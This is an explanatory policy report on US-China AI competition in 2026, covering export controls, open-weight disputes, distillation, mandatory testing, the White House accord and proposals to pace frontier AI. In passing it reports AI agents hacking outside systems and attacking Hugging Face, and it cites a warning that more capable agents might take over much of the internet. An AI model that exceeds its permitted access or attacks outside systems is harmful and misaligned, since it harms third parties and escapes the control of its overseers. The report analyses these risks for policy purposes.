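The public therefore waited about four months for a model of this class, and software developers had some of that time to fix their products. Holding Mythos back would have protected very little if a rival had published similar weights in April, but nobody else had released an equally capable model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

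It is uncertain how much of this Anthropic owed to export controls. Anthropic also needed a lead over OpenAI and Google, which the controls don't affect. By the time Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Anthropic had little of its general lead over China left. But K3 was still significantly worse at hacking, the ability that had worried Anthropic.

In a second case, Anthropic later decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed at the time. The lead over China may have made that decision easier, since Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

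Neither case shows that a longer lead would bring proportionately more safety work. In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, which suggests that companies would use much of their lead to move further ahead. Anthropic's safety policy does promise a delay if the company has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. Export controls could help keep DeepSeek and Moonshot far enough behind to meet the second condition, but not OpenAI or Google.

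## What other policies could relieve the pressure on safety?

A binding rule that required every leading developer to test its models or slow down would relieve the pressure most directly, because no company would fall behind by complying. Outside the European Union, no such rule covered both American and Chinese developers in early December 2026. The United States and China agreed in 2026 to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they did not agree to slow down or require testing. Restricting Chinese models would protect American companies' sales but wouldn't stop those companies from racing each other.

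### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

Kimi K3's release in mid-July brought a long-running argument in Washington into the open. On July 20, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting foreign open-weight models. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, the ideas included:

- putting several Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist, which was expected to cut off American access to their models without a license
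- an official warning about Chinese developers
- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches
- new Commerce Department rules based on its powers over domestic supply chains.

Officials who feared stifling innovation had blocked all four. By July support for action had grown, partly because of Kimi's success. One source described the new approach as slower and more durable than a ban, relying on procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure. In September the FBI and two other agencies did issue an official warning, which accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models.

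On July 24, a group of 77 organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter defending open weights. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The signatories argued that open weights let small companies build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They conceded that a developer can't recall weights after releasing them. But they thought that defenders need tools as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

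Anthropic didn't sign, and Amodei replied on July 27 in a post on the company's website. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning the category. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

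The main disagreement was over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. He wanted to settle such questions by testing each model.

### Do safety warnings protect market share?

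David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources said that leading AI companies or their allies proposed a ban to the administration every three to five months. PPC Land's account of that claim doesn't name the companies.

Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He also argued that a ban would not affect the people he worries about, since criminals and foreign armies are unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses".

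His reply addresses the ban but not the broader suspicion. Chip controls and action on distillation would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, whatever its motives for supporting these measures. Its support for mandatory testing is better evidence of good faith, because testing would apply to its own models and could delay them. The other side had interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and DoorDash, which signed the letter, used Chinese models itself. Google and OpenAI also signed, which shows that selling closed models doesn't determine a company's position.

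Recent attacks support Amodei's point about who misuses models. Attackers breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, they used a Chinese-made, open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on American companies' use of DeepSeek wouldn't have prevented these breaches.

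A ban would ease price pressure more than time pressure. American developers would win back some routine work, and in Tsoy's model, having more customers gives a developer more reason to invest in the kinds of safety customers pay for. But the ban wouldn't slow research at Moonshot or DeepSeek, so the American lead would stay the same. Chinese developers would lose little revenue from companies like Airbnb and DoorDash, which had paid them nothing.

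### Action against distillation

Anthropic bans accounts that it catches distilling its models, but it often can't identify them until they have collected a great deal of output, and the operators keep creating new fake accounts. Amodei therefore argues that no company can solve the problem alone. The signatories of the open-weights letter accepted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying, so the two sides largely agreed on this point.

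Stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead, but it could also mean that the leader loses more of its lead by testing before release. Suppose a rival that distills matches a model four months after its release, while one that can't distill matches it nine months after the leader finishes it. Each month of testing before release would then shorten the leader's time on the market without a matching rival, but only if the rival can't distill.

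| Testing before release | Lead at release if the rival distills | Lead at release if it can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 4 months | 8 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 5 months | 4 months | 4 months |

In this example, the leader is never worse off for stopping distillation, but each month of testing now shortens its lead by a month. A crackdown therefore gives a company more time for safety work, but also a new reason not to use that time.

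Punishing the companies responsible is also difficult. Axios reported that the administration had weighed sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distillation. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the Entity List, yet its GLM models have remained popular, and Coinbase was steering staff toward them in June 2026. The listing didn't stop Z.ai from improving its models either. The House report cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier.

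### What the House chairs recommend

The chairs of the two House committees published their recommendations in November 2026 under five headings:

- build an American alternative
- know which models are running
- share threat information and strengthen defenses
- impose costs on illicit extraction
- set durable rules and work with allies.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports calls to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a restriction would be much narrower than a general ban, so most private companies could keep using the models.

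The chairs compare Chinese AI with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairs expect AI models to be harder to remove, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. Any restriction would face the same difficulty, so the chairs also want better records of what companies run.

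Support for building an American alternative extends beyond the two committees. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported that two senior House Republicans had made a similar appeal for low-cost models.

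Cheap, downloadable American models could reduce dependence on China, but they would do little for safety budgets at OpenAI and Anthropic, because they would take away the same customers as cheap Chinese models. They could also undermine efforts to stop distillation. A Chinese developer could run a downloaded American model on its own computers, where it would have no account to ban and could see all of the model's reasoning.

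### Testing every capable model

Mandatory testing addresses a company's fear of falling behind. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had to test each new model for two months, none of them would fall behind the others. Amodei wants the tests to cover hacking, biological weapons and alignment, and wants to exempt less capable models made by startups and universities.

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws and chip controls had felt like all that was possible, but weren't enough. Anthropic published a more detailed testing proposal around the same time. According to a summary on besthub.dev, it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Outside testers would examine the models, and governments could block dangerous ones and fine companies a share of their global revenue.

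If that summary is right, the proposal could miss important Chinese models. DeepSeek V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit, although later training may have pushed the total over it. Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, so the rule wouldn't cover it unless it spends over $1 billion on AI research. The gap would also grow as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that now takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched a year later by an equally dangerous one trained with only 10²⁵, the limit. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this, but someone would have to run at least some tests to find out whether the model needed the full set.

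Open-weight models need a stricter test than closed ones because users can remove their safeguards. A model that is harmless only because it refuses dangerous requests could pass if offered as a closed service but fail if its weights were released. Amodei cites research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training as one possible way to make open models safer.

He also acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. Acting alone, the United States could still put some pressure on Chinese developers. If it barred American cloud companies from hosting untested models, Moonshot would have to submit K3's successors for testing or lose sales through Amazon's cloud. But anyone could download the weights from elsewhere.

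The American government already tests some models before release, under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. Companies can choose to give the government access up to 30 days ahead, CGTN (2026) reported. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order but said the government also needs the power to block dangerous releases. The administration then kept its testing framework private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune (2026).

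The government has in effect blocked American models without a testing law. In June it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before the models returned. But it has no similar power over a model whose weights a Chinese company has already published. If it regulates only American developers in this way, it will add to their fear of falling behind.

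### The White House accord and binding laws

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The one-page document sets out four levels of checks on the companies, which involve both evaluators from outside and independent oversight at board level (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that breaks its promises faces no legal penalty under it.

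Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed too but called the accord only "a start". On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outside evaluators could make such warnings harder to ignore, if the companies give them enough access and let them publish.

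The accord does little to slow the race. It sets no minimum testing time, and in Gan's model a voluntary pledge doesn't slow the race because each company gains by breaking it. No Chinese developer signed. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding, which would address the incentive to break it but not the absence of Chinese companies.

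Some binding laws already exist. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers in January 2027, according to The Paypers. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover, as The Next Web reported in August 2026.

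| Measure | Legal force | Reach over Chinese developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American testing before release | Voluntary | None, though testers can download open weights after release |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None have signed |
| California and New York laws | Binding | Only developers that meet the size limits and operate there |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Developers that offer models in the EU, with some exemptions for open models |
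| Amodei's testing proposal | Binding if adopted | Depends on Beijing's cooperation |

Size limits in state laws may also exempt some low-cost Chinese developers. California's law applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the number used to pre-train V4-Pro. New York's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, nearly five times Z.ai's 2025 revenue. Lawmakers chose such limits to spare small companies, but a small Chinese company can now publish a model close to the frontier.

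### Calls to slow down together

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier models, alone or by agreement. An agreement would let companies spend longer on safety without falling behind competitors, provided each could trust the others to keep to it.

In June 2026, Anthropic called for an option to slow down in *When AI builds itself*, a report on AI's growing ability to build its own successors. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) considered the report arguably more important than Anthropic's public dispute with the government that month. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies petitioned the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, so that governments could slow it down later if they had to. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests using the talks with China to write joint guidelines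 and prepare ways of checking compliance.

In September, Amodei went further and said that companies must slow down. He was worried partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers would have time to study and correct today's models.

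His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Other AI leaders soon backed a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). The second step may still need new law or government approval, since some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. It would also use up part of the lead over China. If American companies together slowed to three-quarters of their current speed while an independent Chinese rival kept its pace, they would lose three months of lead each year. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight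 model was about three months behind.

In his second essay, in November, Amodei proposed a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier AI development. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in early December he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. He warned against the United States stopping alone.

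These conditions are hard to meet together. China would have to open its data centers to some form of inspection while the United States kept denying it chips, and Beijing already regards the chip controls as hostile. Supporters could answer that the controls give Beijing something to bargain for, but Amodei wants to keep them in place during the talks.

### Could anyone verify a slowdown?

Checking individual training runs would be hard because they can be short. A site the size of Huawei's in Horinger, with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, could complete V4-Pro's pre-training in about four days at the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved when training V3. Using so many chips at once would probably be less efficient, but even a run of a few weeks would give inspectors little time to notice it.

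Data centers are easier to see, and satellite images like those Epoch AI used to study Horinger could reveal a large undeclared site. But the images couldn't show whether its owner was training a new model or answering customers' requests, and they would miss computing that a Chinese company rented abroad.

Embedded evaluators could see much more, including research that a company hasn't released. This matters because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy lets one company race while its competitor thinks both are holding back. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit such evaluators, but an agreement with China would need comparable access to Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek made a modest start by letting Concordia AI publish an assessment that DeepSeek couldn't veto, but Concordia assessed a finished model and didn't observe its development.

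A limit on computing would also have to fall every year to keep up with gains in training efficiency.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. The White House said the two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council used nearly the same words, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirms both points. These official statements promise much less than the AI pact that some reports described.

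Neither government said it would limit training, delay releases or require tests. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the working-level contacts were important. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments".

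*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the incident channel. By mid-November neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning could help the other country contain an attack by a runaway AI agent. But it would come after something had gone wrong, so it wouldn't give any company more time to test.

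Trump showed little interest in going further. He was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down appeals for joint safety work. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had made one such appeal before the summit in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the two governments to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

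Trump's refusal didn't end the talks. In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help Chinese developers, who publish few tests for dangerous capabilities, but sharing a test doesn't oblige anyone to use it. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

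The two leaders met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). He added that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to keep their technological lead. The military agreement may reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it doesn't affect how long OpenAI or Moonshot tests a commercial model. It isn't clear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place.

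### China's proposals

China has shown more interest in building international institutions than in limiting the speed of AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China published an action plan for global AI governance that called for cooperation on development and safety but didn't propose a common pace for frontier models. After the Washington summit, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Mills reports that Xi also said AI should remain "under human control".

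These positions allow for an agreement on particular dangers. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because an outbreak would threaten China too. Such an agreement could require developers in both countries to run the same few tests, even if the countries continued to compete for the lead in AI.

China could also relieve some of the pressure by acting alone. The House report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, American companies would face less price competition from China, though Chinese developers would still be just as close behind them in capability. Criminals abroad would also find it harder to get the most capable Chinese weights.
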